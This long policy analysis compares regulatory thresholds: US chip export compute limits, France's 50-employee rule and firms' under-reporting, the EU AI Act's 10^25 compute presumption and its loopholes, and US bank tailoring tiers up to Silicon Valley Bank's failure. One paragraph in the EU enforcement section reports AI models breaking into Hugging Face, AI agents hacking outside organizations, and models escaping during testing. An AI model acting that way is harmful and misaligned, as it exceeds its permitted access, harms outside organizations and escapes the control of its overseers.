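The limit applies to the computing power supplied to those customers, not to the size of the data center. It equals about 760 H100s, or 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A developer that rented this much for a year and achieved 40% of the rated speed could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years. The match with the EU's threshold may be accidental. A developer using 8-bit numbers could perform about twice as many operations, but the limit would still make the largest training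 runs impractical.

Because the rule adds up computing power, a manufacturer can't avoid it by dividing the same performance among more of the controlled chips. Operators might try dividing it among buildings instead, but Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to data centers linked to share work and data as a whole. That should stop a developer from spreading one training run over several small sites, since the run would require linking them. It does less to stop a customer from renting 10,000,000 TPP from each of five unconnected operators and using each share to run a finished model.

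Another gap is that the license requirement depends on what the exporter knows. A data center that hides its Chinese customers may get its chips, although a later change of use can itself require a license. The rule also appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers abroad. To limit diversion, the new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

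Data centers that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a license if they want to continue. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus theirs on the 12,000,000 figure and the method of adding up linked sites.

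## The French 50-employee rule: measuring how firms stay below a line

Nvidia designed several chips to fit just under American export limits, but one company's products are not enough to estimate how common such behaviour is or what it costs. France has far more data. Its laws have long imposed many duties on firms that reach 50 employees, and its tax and payroll records cover almost every firm in the country. In their 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for the government institute France Stratégie. Economists call such an excess just below a threshold "bunching".

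### What starts at the fiftieth employee

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, list the duties that applied to French firms from 50 employees between 2000 and 2015. A firm that reached 50 employees had to hold elections for a works council, a body of employee representatives whom the employer must consult on matters such as redundancies. It had to give the council a room and a budget of 0.2% of payroll, and give its members paid time off for council work. It also had to set up a health and safety committee, share profits with its employees if its return on equity exceeded 5%, and report all its employment contracts to the government every month. If it wanted to dismiss ten or more people within 30 days for economic reasons, it had to propose a plan to save jobs. In a published parliamentary question, a member of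 the Assemblée nationale counted 34 laws and regulations that begin at 50 employees and put their cost at 4% of payroll.

The rules all used the number 50 but counted employees differently. Labour law used full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers counted as one. The tax form asked for the average number of people employed at the end of each quarter, whatever their hours. Some accounting duties applied to firms with more than 50 employees, rather than 50 or more. A firm could therefore reach the threshold under one law but not under another.

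### An estimate of the cost

In many countries, the number of firms falls steadily with size, forming a nearly straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used departures from that line to estimate what the French duties cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and each manager chooses a size by weighing the value of another worker against the wage. Extra costs above 49 employees should then produce a cluster of firms just below 50, a gap with few firms just above it, and a lower line beyond the gap, because every large firm employs fewer people than it otherwise would.

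The researchers had tax returns for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimate on manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. They put the far side of the gap at about 59 employees. The drop in the line beyond it implied that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on wages. They also estimated a fixed saving of 94% of one worker's yearly wage, which offset part of this cost, perhaps because firms that had to collect information for the government also used it to run themselves better. Hiring a fiftieth worker therefore cost a firm about a fifth of one wage a year in duties (50 × 2.3% − 94%), but at 100 employees the yearly cost was 1.4 wages.

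Garicano and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. With flexible wages, almost all of the loss was the cost of complying, and only 0.02% of GDP was output lost because firms chose the wrong size. In France, minimum wages and unions keep pay from falling, and most of the 3.4% loss in the model came from unemployment.

These figures depend on an assumption about how quickly a firm's output per worker falls as it grows. Other assumed rates gave estimates of the tax from 0.7% to 5.9%. The estimate also leaves out benefits to society, such as lower public health costs if the safety committees prevent accidents.

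Because so many duties started together, nobody could tell which ones caused the cost. Garicano and colleagues tried to separate their effects using small differences in how each law counts employees, but the data were not precise enough. The estimate would have been little help to a legislature that wanted to keep the useful duties and drop the expensive ones. If the duties had started at different sizes, researchers could have measured the response at each. Garicano and colleagues did test the lighter set of duties that began at ten employees, and found almost no continuing cost.

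### Firms that reported 49 and employed more

Employers fill in the number of employees on the tax return themselves, which weakens it as evidence. Askenazy and his co-authors checked the returns against payroll declarations, which employers must file for each worker so that the social security system can calculate pensions and other benefits. When they used these records for 2002 to 2015 to recalculate each firm's size by the tax form's definition, the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared completely.

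Some employers had miscounted, since only 10% to 20% of firms reported exactly the number that the payroll records implied. But carelessness would not produce the pattern around the threshold. The share of firms reporting too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% once the true number reached 50. Firms were most likely to leave out one employee when they had 50, two when they had 51, and so on, which brought the reported number to 49. The pattern was weaker but still present among firms with over 70 employees. Reports that were too high showed no such pattern.

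Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reports mattered much. They pointed to heavy fines, prison sentences and more than 2,000 inspectors, and argued that workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the firms reported all their workers to the payroll system, where false reports carry fines. The firms gave the false number on a tax form, where nobody checks it and it does not usually affect the tax due. False reports could also explain some of the rise in investment per worker. If a firm with 52 workers reports 49, its investment per worker looks 6% higher than it is.

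In practice, firms could avoid having a works council by understating their size on the tax form, even though labour law uses a different count. The share of firms with a council, or at least an attempted election, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported size passed 49, but hardly changed when the true full-time equivalent did. Payments under profit-sharing plans followed the same pattern. The reported number was public and easy to find online, while unions and employees had no access to the records they needed to calculate the legal count.

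An auditor appointed by the works council did have the right to see those records. But a firm that stayed below 50 on paper had no council, so it had no auditor who could discover that it was really above 50. In one case, a firm paid no profit share for 2005, claiming to be too small. It later grew and acquired a works council, whose auditor found in 2009 that the firm had employed 50.31 people in November 2004. The employer's own auditor calculated 49.98. France's highest civil court ruled in the employees' favour in June 2017.

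The same thing could happen with AI laws, which also let companies do their own counting. The audits that Illinois will require, for example, apply only to companies with a model above 10^26 operations. If a company wrongly puts its largest run at 9 × 10^25, no auditor will check the figure. The company may not have to lie, because it can choose the estimating method that gives the lower total. A regulator who saw many models reported just below the line could not tell whether developers had reduced the danger by training smaller models or had only counted differently.

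France at least had a second set of records, kept for another purpose and backed by penalties. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that labour inspectors use these records to find firms that break the rules. For training compute, the closest equivalents would be bills from cloud providers or records of chip purchases.

In the payroll records, firms that reported 49 employees grew about as much as firms that reported 50 or more. Mikayelyan and colleagues, using payroll data from 2015 to 2022, also found no cluster of firms at 49. They did find about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a straight line would predict, spread thinly across that range. If all of these extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018. The researchers call the effect modest and warn that something other than the threshold may cause it. They found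 no sign that firms near the threshold were growing in ways the employee count would miss, by creating subsidiaries, buying machines or taking on apprentices. They had no data on subcontracting, which an earlier study found French manufacturers used to avoid thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

### The 2019 reform: fewer lines and a five-year delay

In May 2019, France passed the PACTE law (Action Plan for Business Growth and Transformation). The government considered the old thresholds hard to understand, complex and a source of anxiety, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. From January 2020, the law grouped most duties at 11, 50 and 250 employees. Several duties that had started at 20 employees moved up to 50, including those to have written workplace rules, contribute to the national housing fund and provide a place for staff to eat. The law also made more laws count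 employees the same way.

Moving duties up to the 50-employee threshold gave firms more reason to stay below it. To compensate, the law now applies many of the duties only after a firm has had 50 or more employees for five calendar years in a row. If the firm drops below 50 for one full year, it is exempt again and the five years start over. A firm with 60 employees that shrank to 49 for all of every fifth year would never owe those duties.

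The delay covers profit-sharing, according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the payroll research. It does not cover employee representation, which stayed under the older labour-law count. A 2017 reform had merged works councils into a committee that starts at 11 employees and gains wider powers at 50. A firm must grant those powers within a year of spending 12 consecutive months above the line, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The two duties therefore begin about three years apart, even though both depend on the 50-employee threshold.

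Evidence of the reform's effect is thin. In tax returns, the number of firms reporting 50 or 51 employees rose from 38% of the number reporting 48 or 49 in 2017 to 52% in 2022. But the gap was already narrowing before the new rules applied. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest two explanations: the five-year delay made employers less anxious about reporting 50, and since 2018 the social security agencies have sent each firm an official headcount. In the payroll data, the excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees was no smaller in 2022 than before. Firms of every size grew faster after 2020, probably because the job market was strong.

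It is also too early to judge the delay's full effect, because the data end in 2022 and a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not owe the delayed duties until 2025. So far, the data can show only whether the promise of a delay made employers more willing to grow.

### An illustration: when a developer would shrink a training run

A simple model with invented numbers shows how several duties at one line could affect an AI developer. Suppose each doubling of training compute, C, adds the same amount to what a model earns, and every operation costs the same. The developer's profit before any legal duties is then:

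profit = a × ln(C) − b × C

Here b is the price of one operation and a measures how much the developer gains from compute. Profit is highest when C = a/b, which means spending a on compute, so a is also the developer's ideal budget.

Now suppose that this ideal run is r times the legal threshold, and that crossing the threshold costs K. By stopping at the threshold, the developer saves K but earns less from a smaller model. It will stop there if:

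a × (ln r − 1 + 1/r) < K

With r = 1.5, the left side is about 0.07a. A duty that costs 7% of the ideal budget therefore holds back developers whose ideal runs are up to about 1.5 times the threshold. Five such duties at the same threshold cost 0.35a and hold back developers whose ideal runs are up to about 2.6 times the threshold. The table compares this with five thresholds at least a doubling apart, which is far enough for a developer to face them one at a time. Its last three rows also assume that the same number of developers have ideal runs in each doubling of compute.

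| | Five duties at one threshold | One duty at each of five thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal runs held back | Up to 2.6 times the threshold | Up to 1.5 times each threshold |
| Largest cut in compute | 62% | 33% |
| Duties escaped by a developer that cuts | 5 | 1 |
| Average cut | 36% | 18% |
| Number of developers that cut | Half as many | Twice as many |
| Total duties escaped | 2.4 times as many | Fewer |

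Separate thresholds lead more developers to change their plans, but each developer changes them less. The percentage cuts add up to the same total either way. Developers escape more duties under a shared threshold, because one cut exempts them from all five.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If each duty costs every developer the same dollar amount, instead of the same share of its budget, the five together hold back runs up to about 2.2 times the threshold. The calculation also assumes that developers count their compute honestly and that a smaller run always produces a less valuable model. A developer with better algorithms, or one that lets its model reason for longer, could make up for some of the lost compute. It would then lose less by stopping at the threshold, so the duties would hold back larger runs. It would also escape the duties with a model that might be as dangerous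 as the one it gave up.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a duty costing 7% of the budget would come to about $7 million for a run 1.5 times that size. Cheaper duties can still lead developers to shrink their runs, because profit changes little near the most profitable size. A developer that cuts its run by 10% loses profit equal to only about 0.5% of its budget. If all the duties at 10^26 cost $500,000 together, developers planning runs up to about 1.12 times the threshold would shrink them to stay below it.

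### Has any AI developer done this?

No AI developer is publicly known to have limited a training run to stay below a legal threshold, but researchers would struggle to detect it if one had. The French studies compare hundreds of firms at each size, while only a handful of models are near 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to tell a model at 9 × 10^25 from one at 1.1 × 10^26.

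Anthropic's announcement about its 2026 models is weak evidence of bunching, because some of those models were far below the line, and a company avoiding the law would stop just short of it. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold. And it had little to gain, because if its largest models are above 10^26, keeping another model below the line would spare it only the work related to that model.

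The incentive to stay below the threshold could grow if California adopts AB 1 and lowers the threshold to 10^25. A run of that size costs only about $7 million, so the same $500,000 in duties would lead developers to scale back runs that would otherwise have been up to about 1.4 times the threshold. The bill's independent evaluators would add to that cost for developers that had to host them.

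## The EU's 10^25 line and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act, like French labour law, applies several duties above a single threshold. Unlike the American state laws, it provides ways to correct misclassifications. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong there, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

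### Capability is the test, and compute is evidence for it

The act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It puts heavier duties on those that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models will cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended to July 2026, places a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

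The EU's AI Act treats compute mainly as evidence of a model's capabilities, presuming that they are high-impact if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. In California, by contrast, compute is part of the definition itself.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level rises as the best models improve. The Center for Data Innovation cites the definition as an example of a legal category that can keep up with technology. But the test is relative, like the standard California uses to review its own definition, so a model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

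A developer whose model is classed as having systemic risk takes on all five duties: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Under Article 55, evaluation includes trying to make the model misbehave, and security covers the hardware the model runs on as well as the model itself (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

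Lighter duties start at a much lower number. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The 10^23 figure is only a guide. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

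### Counting compute and modifying other companies' models

Developers have to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. If it is below, they must keep counting during training and after release, because later refinement could raise the total above the threshold.

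Many companies fine-tune models that others have released, and the full duties would be disproportionate for most of them. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model therefore takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). If an open model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that adds 1.2 × 10^25 becomes responsible for the new version, and one that adds 5 × 10^24 does not. A company that cannot find out the original total uses a third of the legal threshold instead (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, 2025).

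The rule leaves a small gap. If one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the modification is only 31% of the original, so neither company seems to have the heavier duties. The gap is narrower than California's, where two companies can each contribute up to 10^26 operations. A chain of companies could widen the gap if each added just under a third.

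### A large model with modest abilities

A hypothetical company plans a model for translation and office work in all 24 official EU languages. It expects to train the model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations and predicts that it will score well below the leading models on standard tests.

The company has to notify the Commission before training starts. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof and can offer predicted test scores and details of the model's design and data as evidence. The Commission compares these with the best current models and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The company can't get an exemption by promising good safeguards, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way to meet the duties.

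The systemic-risk duties still apply while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the company's argument, all of those duties end on the day it tells the company, and only the lighter duties that start at 10^23 remain. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much better than predicted.

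The procedure lifts either all of the duties or none, so if the model were mediocre at everything except finding software flaws, the Commission could not keep only the security duty. But the guidelines ask for measures in proportion to the risk, so the company might need only a lighter evaluation.

### A distilled model with strong abilities

The student model in the earlier distillation example took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, including those used to write its training text. Suppose a startup trained it on the outputs of a rival's model, and it now matches the best models at writing code and breaking into computer systems. The presumption still wouldn't apply to it, because it took less than a quarter of 10^25 operations.

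Even so, the startup may already have the duties. The legal test is capability, and under the guidelines the duties begin as soon as a model meets it. But when the Commission issued the guidelines, it had not specified which benchmarks would show high-impact capabilities. Under the Commission's reading of the act, developers must notify it only if they cross the compute threshold or heavily modify a model that already has such capabilities. The startup could therefore have the duties without knowing it, and it would not have to tell anyone about the model.

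The Commission would have to designate the model. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, and it must consider the criteria in an annex to the act. The first three, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. A distilled model is likely to rank low on size and compute, since developers distil models to make them small and cheap. The Commission would therefore have to base its decision on other criteria, which it says include capability tests, the number of users and access to tools.

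The duties would clearly apply from the day the startup learned of the designation. After six months it could ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it gave new reasons.

The startup's rival might be in a different position if it had distilled its own model. The guidelines treat anything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, and they mention distillation as one reason for this approach. On that reading, a company would have the same duties for a small version of its own 10^26 model as for the large one. The guidelines do not settle whether this includes a student trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs, which has its own main training run. They are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

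### Pistillo and Villalobos on closing the loopholes

Designation deals with one model at a time. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) instead propose changing how the law counts compute, so that more of these models would cross the threshold automatically. Their paper examines four techniques and predates the guidelines by five months.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Treatment under the AI Act | Proposed change |
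|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None given | Counts toward the total | For the US: count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times | Not addressed | Cover the student if its teacher is above the line, or lower the EU line to 10^24 for such models |
| Expanding a trained model | 20% to 76% | Both stages count, but the saving does not | Lower the EU line to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
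| Longer computation per answer | About 100 times, or 1,000 to 10,000 for mathematics and code | Not counted | Convert the extra computation into training compute |

The 15% figure comes from asking how much extra training produces a detectable improvement. In the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Because results vary between training runs, they look for a fall in error of at least 2%, which requires compute to grow by this factor:

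0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4% increase, which they round up. By the same formula, a company that stays just under the EU's one-third threshold could reduce the error by about 4%, roughly twice the detectable amount. The EU's rule is therefore more lenient toward companies that modify someone else's model, though the original developer must count all of its own fine-tuning.

Their first proposal for distillation would cover a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold. This would include students of what they call an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a company trains but never releases, provided regulators could find out about it. Taken literally, the proposal would also cover a tiny model for phones that had learned a little from a very large one.

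Their second proposal depends on the tenfold estimate, which is an upper bound. Much of the evidence compares student models with their larger teachers and does not show that the two were equally capable. Where Pistillo and Villalobos compare distilled and ordinary language models of equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. If that were typical, a tenfold cut in the threshold would cover many models weaker than those the original threshold was meant to catch. Developers could get these models removed by using their right to rebut, but each would have to apply.

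The proposal on longer answers is the hardest to apply. A model trained with 10^24 operations might normally use about 10^11 to answer a request. If it used 10^14, Pistillo and Villalobos would multiply its training compute by 100, to 10^26, and treat it as over the EU threshold. But whoever runs a model decides how long it computes, so the developer of an open model could end up over the threshold because someone else let it compute for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge a different problem with mathematics and code, where the savings are so large that regulators might have to monitor hundreds of smaller models. They also expect the cost of long answers to discourage some developers from relying on them.

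All of these changes would make the count more accurate, but every duty would still depend on it.

### The record by the end of 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that time its AI Office held discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. The Office still prefers to try these first. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

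There is little public record of how the exceptions have been used. The Commission confirms that it has received information from developers but does not say how many notifications it has received. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no official list, successful rebuttal or designation was publicly known by early December 2026. Some decisions may be confidential, because the act protects trade secrets. The Scientific Panel cannot have contributed much in the first year. In late July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the panel's 60 experts had only recently met for the first time.

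In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the act to postpone other duties but left the threshold at 10^25.

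The Commission has commissioned research on alternatives. Its Joint Research Centre published six reports on general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the centre, considers treating how widely a model is used as a separate test. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues' study of compute, also for the centre, recommended raising the line to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

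Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list, but it would also end the presumption for any of Anthropic's 2026 models that fall between 10^25 and 10^26. If the EU made this change and California passed AB 1, they would swap thresholds, with the EU at 10^26 and California at 10^25.

The Commission can move quickly, as it did with the lower 10^23 line. It consulted the public on the guidelines in April and May 2025, concluded that some of its example models were unrepresentative, and issued the guidelines in July with a different figure from the one it had proposed. But that figure is in non-binding guidelines, while the 10^25 line is in the act itself and is tied to much heavier duties.

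The first big enforcement case may not depend on either number. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research and development before release, although under the guidelines the duty to manage systemic risks begins with the main training run. If the exclusion applies, changing the threshold would not bring these models under the act.

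### One decision for all the duties

The exceptions reduce one harm of a shared threshold, which is that a dangerous model it misses escapes every duty at once. In the earlier illustration with five duties, 100 dangerous models lead on average to 50 cases in which a duty fails to apply. Under a shared threshold, all 50 cases involve the same ten models, so the regulator could correct them with ten designations. If each duty had its own independent proxy, the cases would be spread over about 41 models, and the regulator would have to investigate each one.

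But those ten models are also harder to find, because their developers do not have to file the incident reports that could alert the regulator. The EU's 10^23 line helps, because under it the AI Office can ask for technical documentation on models far below 10^25. Developers of free, open models are largely exempt from that requirement, though, and a distilled model could easily be free and open.

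Delay also affects some duties more than others. The table shows what the Commission could still achieve by designating a model six months after release.

| Duty | Effect of a late designation |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Covers new incidents; earlier ones may have gone unreported |
| Cybersecurity | Protects the model if nobody has stolen it and the developer has not published it |
| Evaluation | May find dangers, but only after the public has had access |
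| Risk reduction | Works for a model on the developer's own servers, but can't recall copies of an open one |

Designation is therefore a reasonable remedy for missing incident reports but a poor one for missing pre-release tests. The Commission could designate a model earlier if it learned of it during training, but a developer below the line has no duty to notify the Commission.

Rebuttal should work better, because the developer knows its own model and has a reason to apply. A developer that benefits from being below the line has no reason to ask for designation. So the EU's exceptions are more likely to exempt harmless models than to cover dangerous ones, unless the Commission looks for dangerous models itself or adds a capability benchmark that developers must report against. It can already add one by delegated act.

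## American bank rules: from one asset line to several tiers

From 2010, a set of stricter rules applied to American banks starting at $50 billion in assets. In 2019, regulators replaced that threshold with several, some based on measures other than size, whereas the EU kept its single threshold and added exceptions. Economists have studied how American banks behaved before and after the change. The 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which was in the lightest of the new tiers, started an argument about whether the change had gone wrong.

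### The $50 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told regulators to take credit ratings out of their rules, also dealt with systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will damage the whole financial system. As a proxy for that danger, Congress used a bank's total assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists what began above $50 billion:

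- stricter capital requirements;
- liquidity requirements, so that the bank had enough cash and easily sold assets to pay people who wanted their money back;
- stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession; and
- a yearly "living will" explaining how the bank could be wound up.

Capital and liquidity rules became stricter still at $250 billion. A lower line, at $10 billion, triggered its own rules, including supervision by a new consumer-protection agency and a cap on debit-card fees. *Size is Overrated*, a March 2018 critique from Money and Banking, counts 5,670 insured institutions, 98% of them community banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and only 38 companies under the stricter supervision.

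Size is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is an imprecise guide to systemic risk. One bank with $60 billion in assets may take deposits from local families and lend to local shops, while another of the same size borrows overnight from investment funds and trades derivatives with every large bank in the country. If the second bank failed, it would be much more likely to cause other banks to fail.

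There is also no size at which banks become dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) points out that each bank is only slightly larger than the next. Regulators already scored the very largest banks on 12 indicators of size, complexity and connections to other firms, and even those scores showed no clear break between systemic banks and the rest. A companion study (Congressional Research Service, 2017) compared banks' loans, deposits, trading and capital. Larger banks tended to have more lines of business and less capital, but individual banks varied so much that no set of criteria was clearly the best.

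### What banks did near $10 billion and $50 billion

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) includes an event study, which measures how share prices move when news arrives. The results implied that investors expected the act to cost banks above the lines more than banks below them. The paper also found that banks just below the lines increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged some borrowers higher rates, so customers bore part of the cost of a rule that did not yet apply to their bank. Liberty Street Economics found a similar reluctance to grow at the lower line. The share of banks near $10 billion that grew past it fell from about 15% before the act to 7% afterwards.

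*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimates the cost of the rules from the cluster of banks just below a line, using a model much like the one economists used for French firms. It estimates that the rules cost a bank with slightly more than $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year. Only about $1 million of that comes from the rules that start at $50 billion, and the rest comes from those that start at $10 billion.

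These sums are small relative to a bank's profit. A $50 billion bank that earns 1% on its assets makes $500 million a year, so $4 million is less than 1% of its profit. Alvero and colleagues call the costs substantial but find them significantly lower than banks' own estimates. As with training runs, even a small cost can keep a bank below the line if its ideal size is only slightly above it. Like the French estimate, this one leaves out any public benefit from the rules.

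### Four categories and five measures

In 2018 Congress raised the general line for these rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, it let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply, but required it to consider risk factors and not only size, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) explains. The Federal Reserve and other regulators responded in 2019 with what they called a tailoring framework. It sorts banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rules Tailoring Enhanced Prudential Standards* sets out:

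- Category I contains the handful of American banks that regulators consider important to the global system.
- Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, or at $75 billion in cross-border activity.
- Category III starts at $250 billion in assets, or at $75 billion in any one of three other measures: short-term wholesale funding, assets outside the bank itself, and commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet.
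- Category IV contains the remaining banks above $100 billion.

Short-term wholesale funding is money a bank borrows for short periods from large lenders, who tend to be the first to withdraw in a panic. Regulators weight this funding by how quickly lenders are likely to withdraw it.

The table shows how these measures would treat a hypothetical bank with $150 billion in assets, depending on its business. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The last column concerns securities that the bank may sell before they mature. If their market price has fallen, banks in the two strictest categories must subtract the loss from their capital.

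| Business of the $150 billion bank | Category | Federal Reserve stress test | Liquidity coverage ratio | Losses on securities it may sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly loans and ordinary deposits | IV | Every two years | None | May be left out |
| $55 billion in short-term wholesale funding | IV | Every two years | 70% of the full requirement | May be left out |
| $80 billion in assets outside the bank | III | Every year | 85% | May be left out |
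| $80 billion in short-term wholesale funding | III | Every year | Full | May be left out |
| $80 billion in cross-border activity | II | Every year | Full | Must be counted |

A bank moves up a tier if it reaches the threshold for any one of the measures, so a bank that cuts its wholesale funding stays in the higher tier if its cross-border business is still above the threshold. By contrast, the American chip rule of 2022 applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia could avoid it just by slowing the links between chips.

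The extra measures affect smaller banks less than the table may suggest, because regulators set the same $75 billion threshold for all of the measures. That is 30% of a $250 billion bank's assets but 75% of a $100 billion bank's, so the smaller bank would need a very unusual business to reach it. For most banks, total assets still decide the category, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (2026).

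That study also tested whether the clusters moved when the lines did, using banks' quarterly filings from 2016 to 2023. Before the $50 billion line was removed, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Larger banks are rarer, so more than half would be expected there even without a rule. If the number of banks above a given size halves each time that size doubles, the expected share is about 60%. After the line was removed, the cluster shrank and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

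New clusters of banks appeared below $100 billion and, more faintly, below $250 billion. The study suggests that the difference reflects the duties that start at each line. At $100 billion, a bank becomes subject to two new kinds of duty, Federal Reserve stress tests and liquidity rules. At $250 billion, it mostly faces stricter versions of duties it already has. Dividing the duties did not end bunching, but it let researchers see which step banks minded more. Researchers could not make this comparison with the French data, where dozens of duties start at 50 employees.

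This finding rests on a small sample. Five banks crossed $100 billion from below after the change, compared with four before it, and the study counts the same banks again each quarter. Pandemic deposits and inflation were also increasing banks' assets at the time. Too few banks were near the $700 billion line to test for an effect there.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. When investment in start-ups boomed, these customers deposited cash faster than SVB could lend it, and its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. SVB put much of the money into long-term securities backed by the government. They were unlikely to default, but they lost value in 2022 as interest rates rose and newer securities paid more. By the end of that year, the securities SVB planned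 to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap nearly as large as its $16 billion in shareholders' equity.

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. More than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more when California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. It was the second-largest bank failure in American history at the time.

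SVB had entered category IV in 2021. Under the original Dodd-Frank line, it would have been in the stricter group already when it had $71 billion. As it was, several duties never reached it before it failed:

- The Federal Reserve would first have stress-tested it in 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion.
- It was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, because its short-term wholesale funding, as regulators weighted it, was below $50 billion.
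- It did not have to run its own stress tests for regulators, and its parent company did not need a living will.
- It could leave losses on securities it might sell out of its capital.

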